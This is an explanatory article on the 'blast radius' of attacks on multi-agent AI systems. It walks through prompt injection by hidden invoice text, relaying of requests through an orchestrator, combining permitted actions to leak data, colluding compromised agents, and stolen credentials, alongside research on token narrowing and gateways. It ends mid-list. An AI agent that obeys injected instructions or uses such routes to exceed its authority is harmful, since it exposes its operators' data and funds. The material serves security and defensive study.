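# Blast radius of attacks on multi-agent systems, and how unaudited coordination enlarges it

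## What blast radius means in a system of agents

In computer security, the blast radius of an attack is the range of systems, data and actions that one successful attack can affect. Cloud engineers used the term before anyone applied it to AI. It matters for AI because companies now give language models, the programs behind chatbots, access to email, databases and payment systems. Some have also begun to connect several models so that one can hand work to another. An attacker who takes control of one model may then reach things that only the others have permission to access.

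### Agents, tools and credentials

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop, in which a language model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. The model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, and each kind of action available is a tool. Tools can send mail, query a database or run commands on a computer. Most need a credential, meaning a key, password or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. Many of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. They show the service that somebody granted permission, but not which agent is using them.

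A multi-agent system is a set of agents that pass tasks, messages or data to one another. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can read and write. In a common layout, one agent, the orchestrator, divides up a task and gives the parts to sub-agents. Multi-agent systems are still unusual. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found few that had deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding software that starts worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

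The most important attack here is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white text to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. A person wouldn't see it, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as its real instructions, with nothing that reliably separates the two.

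A compromised agent is one whose actions an attacker wholly or partly determines. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent systems, models the simplest case by adding malicious instructions to one agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and leaving the other agents unchanged. In one variant, the compromised agent just produces contradictory or wrong output, which the other agents have to work with.

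### From explosives to cloud accounts

The blast radius of a bomb or mine is the distance from the explosion within which it does damage. How the phrase entered computing is hard to trace. Rich (2015), in *Cloud Security Best Practice*, says he first heard it from Shannon Lietz of DevSecOps.org. By then he had been advising companies for years to limit the blast radius by splitting their cloud systems across several accounts, because the provider keeps accounts completely separate. According to the post, published on Securosis, an intruder in one account can reach another only through the specific connections that the owner has allowed.

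Amazon's cloud division, AWS, adopted the phrase for accidents as well as attacks. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post, relays a keynote in which Peter DeSantis of Amazon explained why AWS had put a small backup power supply in every rack. Larger units would have needed their own room, and a problem there would have affected far more machines. AWS's documentation page *What is a cell-based architecture?* bases its model on ships, whose bulkheads confine the water from a breached hull to one compartment. Some engineers deliberately break their own running systems to learn how those systems handle failure, and *Principles of Chaos Engineering* tells them to minimize the blast radius of each experiment. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* opens by explaining why with the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which began as a test of backup power for the coolant pumps. Inclusive Naming's *Word List* recommends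 replacing "blast radius" with "extent" or "affected components" because of the term's military origin and the risk of mistranslation.

All of this advice depends on isolation. Accounts, racks and compartments limit damage because little passes between them, and the owner can list what does. A multi-agent system consists largely of the allowed connections that Rich treated as exceptions, and agents often send free text over them.

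### Chance, reach and realized damage

Writers use "blast radius" in two senses. In AWS's keynote, it referred to the extent of an incident's impact, which an investigator can measure afterwards. Open Measure's *Blast Radius (Dictionary Entry)*, which cites Microsoft material from 2020, defines it as the set of all privileges of an entity, including hidden and transitive ones. A privilege is transitive when the entity gets it through something else. For example, an account may have no right to open a database but have the right to log in as an administrator who can. An attacker who took over the entity would gain these privileges, which exist before any attack takes place.

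The reach of a compromised agent is everything it could affect, directly or through other agents, whether or not it does. Realized damage is the harm an attack does before someone stops it. From here on, blast radius means everything an attack could affect, so for an attack that takes over a single agent, it equals that agent's reach.

The remaining quantity is the chance that the attack succeeds. Reid and colleagues follow standard risk management in making risk depend on likelihood and severity, and reach and realized damage are both part of severity. Defences act on these quantities separately. A filter that catches more malicious mail lowers the chance of success but doesn't change the reach. Taking a permission away from an agent lowers the reach but doesn't make the agent harder to fool. Faster detection changes neither but reduces the realized damage. So a company can make its agents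 harder to fool every year and still face a worse possible loss if it also keeps connecting them to more things.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation, formally defines the potential blast radius. The system's operators rate each resource from 0 to 1 by how much harm its misuse could do. Each agent has a scope, which is the set of resources it may use, and a budget that its actions consume. Its maximal blast radius is the set of resources within its scope whose rating does not exceed its remaining budget. For example, an agent that started with a budget of 0.5 and has consumed 0.2 has 0.3 left, so it can no longer use a database rated 0.4, even if the database is within its scope.

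The formula counts only what the compromised agent itself may use. If a second agent with a wider scope will carry out its requests, the attacker can reach more than the formula counts. The problem predates AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's permissions for X, whether he can change those permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. In a system of agents, one must also check whether O'Hara can send a message to an agent that has access to X and follows the instructions it receives.

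### Least privilege, lateral movement and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. In their example, an airline's reservation clerks can book and cancel seats for passengers they can name but cannot print a passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request has to go to a manager.

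In lateral movement, an intruder who has compromised one machine or account moves to others until he finds what he came for. MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, includes internal spearphishing as a form of lateral movement. The attacker takes over one employee's account and emails colleagues from it, and they are more likely to open an attachment because the mail comes from inside the company. Other techniques in the catalogue, such as using stolen access tokens and planting malicious content in shared folders, have close equivalents among agents.

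A confused deputy is a program that somebody tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was sufficient, and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

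Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. His solution was to have users pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a token that identifies the file and carries the right to write to it, so nobody can pass on a right they lack.

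Reid and colleagues list the confused deputy among the failures of multi-agent systems. An agent tends to treat a task it receives as already approved upstream, and many designs never check the request again against what the person at the start of the chain wanted. The problem is probably harder to fix in agents than in Tymshare's compiler, because the compiler took one file name from its users, whereas an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, which an attacker can word in any number of ways.

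### What identity and audit would mean

An agent's coordination capabilities are its abilities to delegate tasks, start other agents, message them, share memory with them and carry out multi-step plans. For each of these, the system's operators can verify which agent is acting and record what it did and at whose request.

| Capability | Verified identity | Audited record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegating a task | The recipient can verify which agent sent the task and for which person | The log ties the task to the original request and to every agent that passed it on |
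| Starting another agent | The new agent gets its own identity, not a copy of its parent's credential | The log shows which agent started it, with what permissions, and when it stopped |
| Sending messages | The sender signs the message; a name in the text is not enough | The log keeps the full text, the sender and all recipients |
| Sharing memory | Only identified agents can write, and each entry carries its writer's identity | The log shows who wrote, changed and read an entry, and what outside material it came from |
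| Carrying out a plan in several steps | Every step carries the identity of the agent performing it | The log joins the steps, so that a reviewer can judge the sequence as a whole |

Coordination without verified identities and a reliable, examined record is unaudited. A reliable record is hard to keep. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed recording break-ins instead of preventing them, and compared this to a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get the papers but the next user will see the damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because a clever intruder can undo the traces. In a system of agents, the evidence is also scattered. Reid and colleagues point out that the context and reasoning behind a task may sit in several agents' separate histories, with no single record of the whole.

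Examining agents' messages may not reveal an attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, describes two compromised agents that coordinate through messages that obey the protocol and look harmless to an observer. A reviewer with a complete log of these messages might still learn nothing from them. The survey adds that when two such agents agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

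Stopping an action requires an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. A log or an identity check can't do this by itself. The enforcement point can distinguish between actions only as well as the information it receives allows.

### Five agents in an invented office

The example here and in later calculations is a hypothetical system of five agents, small enough to count by hand. A permitted action is one entry in an agent's list of permissions, such as "read a supplier's bank details", and no two agents share an entry.

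| Agent | Job | Permitted actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Reads mail from outside | 10 |
| Planner | Assigns work to the others | 0 |
| Records | Reads the database | 40 |
| Payments | Pays suppliers | 20 |
| Reporter | Sends mail to outsiders | 30 |

Suppose an email with hidden instructions compromises Intake. Intake can perform 10 actions on its own, and if Planner turns down every irregular request, the attacker's reach ends there. If Planner relays Intake's requests to Records, the reach grows to 10 + 40 = 50. Adding Reporter raises it to 80, and adding Payments raises it to 100, which is everything the office can do. The attacker reaches all 100 actions without stealing a credential or breaking any software, and some agent had permission to perform each of them.

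The figure of 100 is an upper limit on the number of actions an attacker could reach. It assumes that Planner passes on whatever it receives and that the other agents comply. Whether they do depends on their instructions, the checks around them and the defaults of the software framework, and the likelihood needs a separate estimate. The count also treats all actions as equal, although a single payment to the wrong account could do more harm than all 40 database actions together. The actual damage may be tiny if someone stops the attacker early, for example after one misdirected email.

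Even so, the count is useful because it includes actions an agent can reach through other agents, which a list of permissions leaves out. Planner has no permitted actions, so an agent-by-agent review would rank it the least dangerous of the five. But if it can assign work to all the others, a compromised Planner reaches all 100 actions.

Having each agent verify the sender of a task would not be enough here. When Payments receives a task from Planner, the check succeeds because Planner really did send it. Payments, or an enforcement point in front of it, would have good grounds to refuse the task only if the request carried a history showing that it began in an email from a stranger.

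An attack can reach beyond the compromised agent's own permissions in three ways. The first is borrowed authority, as in the relay through Planner, where Intake is the only compromised agent but the others use their own permissions on its behalf. The second is combined actions, where each step can be allowed on its own even though the sequence should not be. For example, Records may read bank details and Reporter may write to outsiders, so together they can leak the details. Records has 40 actions and Reporter has 30, which makes 1,200 possible pairs, and no list of permissions includes these pairs. The third is a spreading compromise, where the attacker's instructions pass from one agent to another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that agents forward and summarize one another's messages and store them in shared memory, and that a message can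 carry control as well as information. If Records follows instructions that came from Intake and passes them on, both agents are compromised, and shutting down Intake no longer ends the attack.

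## How delegation widens what a compromised agent can reach

An agent that hands a task to another agent usually has to pass on some authority, because the second agent needs permission to use its tools. How much an attacker gains by compromising the second agent depends largely on the credential that carries this authority.

### One request with two kinds of credential

Suppose a manager in the five-agent office asks Planner whether the company has paid a supplier's March invoice. Planner, the orchestrator, passes the question to the sub-agent Records, which looks up the payment with a database tool.

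The simplest way to delegate is to share a bearer credential. The company gives Planner one key that works for every service in the office, and Planner gives Records a copy. Records sends the key with its query, and the database checks that the key is valid and returns the answer. Nothing in the query shows which agent sent it, or that the manager asked about only one invoice.

Suppose the supplier has hidden instructions in a note on the invoice, and Records follows them. Records is permitted only 40 actions on its own list, but the key also works for the payment system and the outgoing mail. The attacker can therefore reach all 100 actions in the office without persuading Planner or any other agent to help. If Records sends the key to an outside address, the attacker can keep using it after the company shuts Records down, until somebody cancels the key.

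The alternative is to issue a new, narrower token at each step. The manager logs in, and an authorization server (the software that issues tokens) gives Planner a token that names the manager, lets Planner request reads of payment records, and expires in ten minutes. Planner sends this token to the server and asks for one that Records can use. The server issues a token that only allows reading this supplier's payments and expires in one minute. It also ties the token to a cryptographic key that only Records holds, and Records must prove it holds the key each time it uses the token. An enforcement point in front of the database checks the proof, the expiry time and the action, then logs the query with the names of the manager, Planner and Records.

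If Records follows the hidden instructions under this arrangement, the attacker can read one supplier's payments for up to a minute, and a stolen copy of the token is useless without the key. A compromised Planner is also less dangerous, because it can ask for tokens only within the manager's request, whereas before it could set any agent to work on anything. A request that began with a stranger's email should fail at the first exchange, because the server has no manager's authority to pass on. That protection disappears if the company gives Intake a standing permission to start payments.

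An attacker can still use a narrow token for anything the task allows. If the manager had asked the office to pay the invoice, Payments would hold a token for making a payment, and a hidden instruction that changed the account number might succeed unless the token also specified which account to pay.

### What the standards contribute

To build the second arrangement, a company would have to combine several standards. Most of them extend OAuth, which lets a person authorize a program to use a service without giving the program their password.

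In token exchange, Planner trades its token for one that Records can use. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the manager, so the database cannot tell Records from the manager. In delegation, the token names both the manager and the agent acting for the manager. If the chain has several agents, the token nests each earlier agent's record inside the next one's, so the database would receive a token with Records as the current actor and Planner nested inside.

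The standard allows a program to specify a smaller scope when it asks for the new token, but does not require it. The new token may be an ordinary bearer token, as in the standard's own example, where it lasts for a minute. Cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it.

The standard also requires a service that receives a token to base its decision on the person named and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe all earlier actors as "informational only", so Payments would violate the standard if it refused a task because Intake appeared in the task's history. Even if Payments could act on that history, it would show that Intake had handled the request but not that Intake had just read an email from a stranger.

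McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications also represent delegated actors inconsistently across token formats. When agents work across company boundaries, a service may therefore not recognize the record that another company's server has written. The document, dated April 2026, is an individual proposal for a common format.

Workload identity gives each running program its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses SPIFFE, a widely used standard that also replaces the programs' keys automatically. The database can then verify that a query came from Records. But the identity doesn't limit what Records may do or show whether Records is following the manager or an attacker, so a hijacked Records still passes the check.

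To make a stolen token useless, the system has to tie it to its holder's identity or to a key. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies DPoP, which requires a program to prove that it holds the key and lets services detect when a token is reused. DPoP does not limit what a token permits, so an agent that legitimately holds a broad token can use all of its permissions.

Capability tokens, such as macaroons and Biscuit, address breadth directly. They are a form of the capability that Hardy recommended for the compiler. Any holder can add restrictions to such a token but cannot remove them. Planner could therefore add "only this supplier" by itself before passing the token to Records, but if it didn't, Records would receive everything that Planner had. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that macaroons only partly tie a token to its holder and provide neither key replacement nor an audit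 log.

One review of nine standards found that none meets every requirement for safe delegation. It also found no standard way to combine the parts so that every handover produces a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent, with software outside the model enforcing those limits. The findings rest on the reviewers' own interpretation of the specifications, and the reviewers invite readers to dispute individual ratings.

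### What common frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that the attacker completely controls what the model writes, and ask what the surrounding software would still prevent. They consider four threats:

- A confused deputy: hidden instructions make an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker.
- Token theft: the attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
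- Privilege escalation: hidden instructions make an agent obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- A compromised sub-agent: the attacker takes over an agent that received more authority than its part of the work required.

They derive eight requirements from these. Authority must be traceable to a person, must only narrow as agents pass it on, and must be tied to its holder. Tokens must be short-lived, keys must change regularly, and cancelling a token must take effect promptly everywhere. The system must keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Most important, in their view, software outside the model must decide whether to allow each action, since an attacker who controls the model would otherwise control the decision too.

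They first built a baseline system in which a primary agent passes one broad bearer credential unchanged to its sub-agents and the model itself decides what is permitted. All four attacks succeeded, as they were bound to, because the baseline meets none of the eight requirements. The result is informative only if real systems resemble the baseline.

The paper examines three popular libraries for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, the three libraries met none of the requirements and prevented none of the attacks. The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, which was run with a scripted agent in place of a model to see whether the tool carried out calls outside the task. The findings for CrewAI and AutoGen come from inspecting the code that executes tools, and those for MCP come from reading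 the specification. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, cited in the paper, found that LangGraph and two other toolkits don't, by default, check each call's actual arguments before executing it.

These findings concern the three libraries' default behavior. None of them is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks around them. The comparison doesn't cover how many do.

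The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does better because it restricts where a token can be used. MCP's *Authorization* (July 2026 revision) requires a server to reject any token issued for a different server and forbids it to pass such tokens on. An attacker who steals a token for the mail server therefore can't use it on the database. This protection depends on support from the authorization server, according to MCP's security guidance (2026). Authorization is also optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the agent should take credentials from their environment instead.

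MCP doesn't narrow authority from one agent to the next, and a program's authority can grow within a session. If a server rejects a request for lack of permission, the program is supposed to ask for a new token that covers both the permissions it requested before and the additional ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. A long session can therefore end with a much broader token than it started with, and an agent that copies its token to a sub-agent late in the session hands over all the accumulated permissions.

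Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP as partly meeting several of their eight requirements, but their two tables differ on three: key replacement, cancellation and audit. In one table, MCP partly covers key replacement and cancellation but not audit. In the other, it partly covers audit but not key replacement or cancellation. Both tables support the main conclusion that MCP has no narrowing between agents.

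Deployed MCP servers may be less secure than the specification. The paper cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, who examined 7,973 MCP servers on the internet and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw.

### The 2,000 simulated scenarios

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, about 160 lines of Python that sits between the agents and their tools. Much as in the second office arrangement, each handover produces a narrower, short-lived token for one identified agent, and the broker checks every tool call. It blocked all four attacks and eleven others aimed at the broker, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to respond. As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, an attacker who could present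 a victim's identity as well as its token got through, so the protection against token theft is only as strong as the system that verifies identities.

The broker cannot block every confused-deputy attack, because it rejects only actions that fall outside the token. An attacker can still trick an agent into taking a harmful action that the token allows.

A simulation measured blast radius across 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a bearer credential, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 every time. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 actions on average.

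The 5,400-fold reduction follows from the simulation's setup. The simulated credential was valid for every action, so the first count had to be 8,100. The broker limits a sub-agent to its task, so the second count is the average size of the generated tasks. With tasks of 50 actions each, it would have been 50. The simulation does not show how broad credentials are in real companies, and a company that already gives each agent its own limited key would gain much less from the broker.

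The paper puts less weight on the ratio than on what happens as a system grows. If a company doubled its tools to 16,200 actions, a compromised sub-agent with the universal key could reach twice as much, while one with a narrow token could reach no more than before. This is sound and probably the best argument for narrowing, though the 2,000 simulations add little to it.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. They also have not yet tried the broker inside any of the frameworks or with a live model making the decisions. The count of 1.5 covers only what the sub-agent's own token permits. A sub-agent with almost no permissions may still cause harm through the data it sends, such as a false report to its orchestrator, without gaining any extra authority.

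### A bound that never grows along a chain

*Bounded Agents* offers a mathematical guarantee where *Delegation Without Trust* offers tests. The guarantee concerns the maximal blast radius defined earlier, which is easier to reason about as a formula. For the agent at position i in a chain of delegation, let R(i) be the resources in its scope, C(i) the ceiling of its budget, and U(i) the amount already used. If w(r) is the weight of a resource r (its harm rating from 0 to 1), the agent's maximal blast radius is

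B(i) = { r in R(i) : w(r) ≤ C(i) − U(i) }.

An agent with a ceiling of 0.6 that has used 0.2, for example, has 0.4 left and can't use a resource weighted 0.5.

Each weight combines three ratings between 0 and 1. By default, the number of people and systems affected and the difficulty of reversing the damage each count for 0.4, and the sensitivity of the data counts for 0.2. In the paper's examples, a calendar entry has a weight of 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and sending an external email 0.78. The agent with 0.4 left could still use the team document but not the customer record.

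The theorem states that B(i) is always contained in B(i−1), so no agent has a larger maximal blast radius than the agent that delegated to it. The proof rests on three rules that software outside the model must enforce:

- The new agent's scope is the overlap between its delegator's scope and the scope of its own role, so R(i) is contained in R(i−1).
- Its ceiling is no higher, so C(i) ≤ C(i−1).
- It inherits everything its delegator has already used, so U(i) ≥ U(i−1).

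The last two rules ensure that the new agent has no more budget left than its delegator. Any resource within the new agent's scope and remaining budget is therefore also within the delegator's scope and remaining budget. The same argument applies to each further step, which proves the result for the whole chain.

The theorem allows the blast radius to stay the same at every step. To tighten the bound with each handover, the paper suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 each time. If the agent above delegates, its sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.42 and inherits the 0.2 already used, which leaves 0.22. That is enough for the calendar entry but not for the team document. Another handover lowers the ceiling to 0.294 and leaves 0.094, which is too little for any of the five resources in the paper's illustrations.

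The default is therefore quite strict. Even if a session started with a ceiling of 1, one handover would lower it to 0.7, and the next agent could not send external email, which has a weight of 0.78. An operator whose sub-agents must email customers would need a higher ceiling, a smaller reduction per handover or a lower weight for email, each of which loosens the bound.

The author tested the implementation on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and all 99 gave the predicted result. The code is public, which makes these results easier to check than the broker's. The proofs are short, but nobody has verified them by machine, and they depend on operators assigning sensible weights.

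### Parallel sub-agents and the same budget

The theorem compares one agent with its delegator. But an orchestrator often starts several sub-agents at once, and the theorem doesn't limit what they can do together.

Suppose an orchestrator has a ceiling of 0.6, and using a resource consumes its weight. After using 0.2, the orchestrator starts two sub-agents with the same ceiling. Each starts with that 0.2 counted as used, so it has 0.4 left. If each sub-agent uses a different document weighted 0.4, total consumption is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0, well above the ceiling. Ten sub-agents could bring the total to 4.2.

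The theorem still holds, because neither sub-agent used anything outside the orchestrator's blast radius. The definition compares each resource separately with the remaining budget, so both documents are in the orchestrator's blast radius even though its budget was enough for only one. Two sub-agents with separate accounts can use both documents.

Cutting the ceiling to 70% of its value reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Each sub-agent could add 0.22, so two of them could bring the total to 0.64, which is still over 0.6.

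A single budget counter for the whole session would prevent parallel sub-agents from overspending, provided the enforcement point updates it before allowing each action. *Bounded Agents* meets most of this requirement. It updates the budget in one indivisible step before an action runs, and it requires the enforcement point to handle simultaneous requests one at a time when applying a separate rule against prohibited combinations of actions. But it defines consumption along a single delegation chain and doesn't specify whether sub-agents working in parallel share a counter, so an implementer could follow the definitions and still allow overspending. This gap matters because coding software that starts workers in parallel is the main kind of multi-agent system that companies have deliberately deployed.

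### Whether more agents always means more reach

Each additional agent discussed so far has been a risk, but a company can also add an agent to check another. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to tell the two cases apart.

The analysis starts with a fixed list of 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, it searches for the smallest groups of participants, whether agents or the human user, that can bring it about. The group for deleting a file has one member if the assistant can do it alone and two if the user has to approve.

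Chen and colleagues use the term "authority replication" for cases where an added agent can bring about the same outcomes as an existing one, independently of it. In authority separation, the existing agent needs the added one to achieve an outcome it could previously achieve alone. Both arrangements add an agent, but only authority separation requires an attacker to get more than one participant to cooperate.

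The researchers applied the method to three coding tools (OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI) by inspecting their source code and running experiments in simulated environments.

| Tool and setting | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Participants needed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
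| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.993 |

In Codex's Ask setting, where the user approves some requests, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only with the user. In the Full Access setting, it can bring about all of these alone, plus two more, for a total of 599. Switching from Ask to Full Access therefore nearly doubles what an attacker who compromised the assistant could do without the user, even though it barely changes what the whole system can do.

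OpenCode's Plan setting is meant for planning and stops the main agent from editing files with the usual editing tool. But the agent can still run commands and delegate to other agents that run them, so Plan allows the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build setting, all without the user's involvement. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes command execution altogether, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

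Chen and colleagues compare participants by scoring each one on every outcome. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if the smallest group that needs it to achieve the outcome has two members, 1/3 if that group has three, and so on. Its overall score is the average over all 599 outcomes. The Codex assistant in Ask can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 in a group of two, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

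Sub-agents in Codex score 0.764, the same as the main agent, because they inherit its permissions. In OpenCode, every kind of sub-agent matches the main agent's score of 0.896, including Explore, whose job is to look through code. Both are clear cases of replication. Gemini CLI restricts some of its sub-agents more. Without Model Review, its Investigator scores only 0.115, and a sub-agent that answers questions about the tool scores 0.

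Starting ten more assistants in Codex therefore doesn't let an attacker reach anything new, but it does give the attacker more chances to compromise one. If each assistant had an independent 2% chance of being compromised during a job, the chance that at least one of ten was compromised would be about 18%. Copies of the same model that read similar material would tend to fail together, so the real increase is probably smaller.

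Replication adds no reach here because all the copies have the same permissions. The agents in the office have different permissions, so Planner's relaying extends Intake's reach.

Model Review in Gemini CLI is an example of separation. It adds a second model that must approve nearly everything the assistant does, which sharply reduces what a compromised assistant can do alone. The number of possible outcomes stays at 552, but the assistant's score in the permissive Yolo setting falls from 0.916 to 0.468.

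How much protection this gives depends on the reviewer. Chen and colleagues count any required reviewer as a full participant, even a careless one, and they cite a report from Anthropic that people accept most permission prompts. An attacker who controls the assistant needs only to get the reviewer's approval, not to compromise the reviewer. A model reviewer that reads the same hidden instructions as the assistant may also be fooled by them. Attackers can also target the reviewer directly. In Codex's Auto setting, a model replaces the user as reviewer, and it can cause 134 of the outcomes without the assistant.

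The scores weight all 599 outcomes equally, regardless of severity, and apply only to the versions tested. Errors would mostly make the tools look safer than they are. If the researchers missed a way to achieve an outcome, the tool can do more than the table shows, or do it with fewer participants.

### Whether agents only inherit old permissions

Some security professionals think this attention to delegation is misplaced. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The argument has some force, because companies gave people and programs more permissions than they needed long before they had agents. If an agent working under an employee's login can read the payroll, so can the employee and anyone who steals the employee's password. If the employee doesn't need that permission, removing it would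 stop all three from reading the payroll.

Excessive permissions are common. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms, conducted by 1Password, which sells credential management software. At about four in ten organizations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them, and 40% of developers gave agents access that stayed active after the task ended. A company could fix both problems without knowing anything about delegation chains.

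The objection applies best to personal assistants. According to The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026), these agents usually work within their owner's permissions, so their blast radius is relatively small. The objection also applies to sub-agents in Codex, which inherit their parent's permissions and can't cause any outcome the parent couldn't.

An agent shared by several people needs enough access to serve all of them, and The Hacker News points out that it can then do things for a user that the user was never authorized to do. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott, Immuta's security chief, calls this a different problem from employees gradually accumulating permissions. An agent may act for several people with different permissions and create another agent for part of the work, which leads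 to access decisions that nobody anticipated when the company deployed the first agent. He recommends giving the second agent only the access its task requires.

Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* argues that excessive permissions did little harm while people held them, because employees mostly understand what they shouldn't open and fear the consequences, whereas an agent may use any permission that helps it finish a task. Agents may well be more likely to misuse a permission, but its reach is the same whoever holds it.

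None of these sources measures how much of an agent's reach comes from old permissions and how much from delegation, but the office example shows how one could separate them. Suppose an audit finds that Records needs only 15 of its 40 permissions, and the company removes the other 25. If Planner still relays everything, a compromised Intake can reach 75 actions instead of 100. Intake can take 10 of those itself and reaches the other 65 through agents that need all their remaining permissions, so another permissions audit would find nothing to remove. To reduce the 65, the company would have to stop Planner from relaying Intake's requests or limit what each request can authorize.

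## How permitted actions combine into forbidden outcomes

Even when every request is limited, an attacker can do harm by combining two permitted ones. Suppose the manager in the five-agent office asks Planner to check a supplier's bank details and then email the supplier about a late payment. Records receives a token for reading that supplier's details, and Reporter receives a token for sending one email. A compromised Planner can put the bank details into the email and give Reporter the attacker's address. Unless Reporter's token also fixes the recipient, the details leave the company without either agent exceeding its permissions. The permission lists can't forbid this combination because they cover only single actions, and the office needs both.

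### Why separate checks miss the combination

Permitted actions can combine into a forbidden outcome even when a single agent takes all of them. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B, an open-weights model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the user had consented to only a limited total. With no guard, the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made almost no difference (20 of 60). A guard that kept a running total and refused any action that would exceed the limit reduced the number to 0 and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

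The running total worked because one guard received every disclosure. When several agents share a job, there may be no such guard. In the office, the database's log shows that Records read some bank details, and the mail server's log shows that Reporter sent an email. Reporter received the text from Planner with nothing to show that part of it came from the database. Someone who reviewed either agent alone would find routine work.

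*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this with several agents that each hold one harmless table. One table might link customer numbers to names, another might link them to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. An attacker who questioned the agents in turn could work out that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring his heart at home. The paper also includes scenarios in which the combined answers reveal nothing private, to test whether the agents can tell the difference.

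| How the agents decided | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each judged questions alone | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Each took several votes of its own | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| All shared their histories and voted | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The first figure in each cell is the share of private facts that the attacker failed to infer, and the second is the share of harmless questions that the questioner answered. When Qwen3-32B agents judged alone, attackers failed 31.1% of the time, but so did harmless questioners. The agents were therefore not distinguishing between the two, and neither were the Gemini agents.

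Sharing histories helped a great deal but may not be the main cause of the improvement. With two of the three models, agents did even better when they shared nothing and refused if any of their own repeated votes was negative, although they also refused more harmless questions. Agents in both voting methods also had a list of sensitive combinations, which the agents judging alone lacked. The attacker always started with a correct plan, so a real attacker would probably learn less.

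### A session history outside the model

*Bounded Agents*, the source of the delegation rules described earlier, combines them with a check on combinations. It works as follows:

1. The operators sort every tool into an action type, such as "read", "write" or "send externally".
2. They list pairs of types that must not both occur in one session. A session covers one task and all the agents that work on it.
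3. Every tool call passes through a gateway, which is an enforcement point outside the model. The gateway keeps a history of the action types used so far, and nothing the model writes can alter it.
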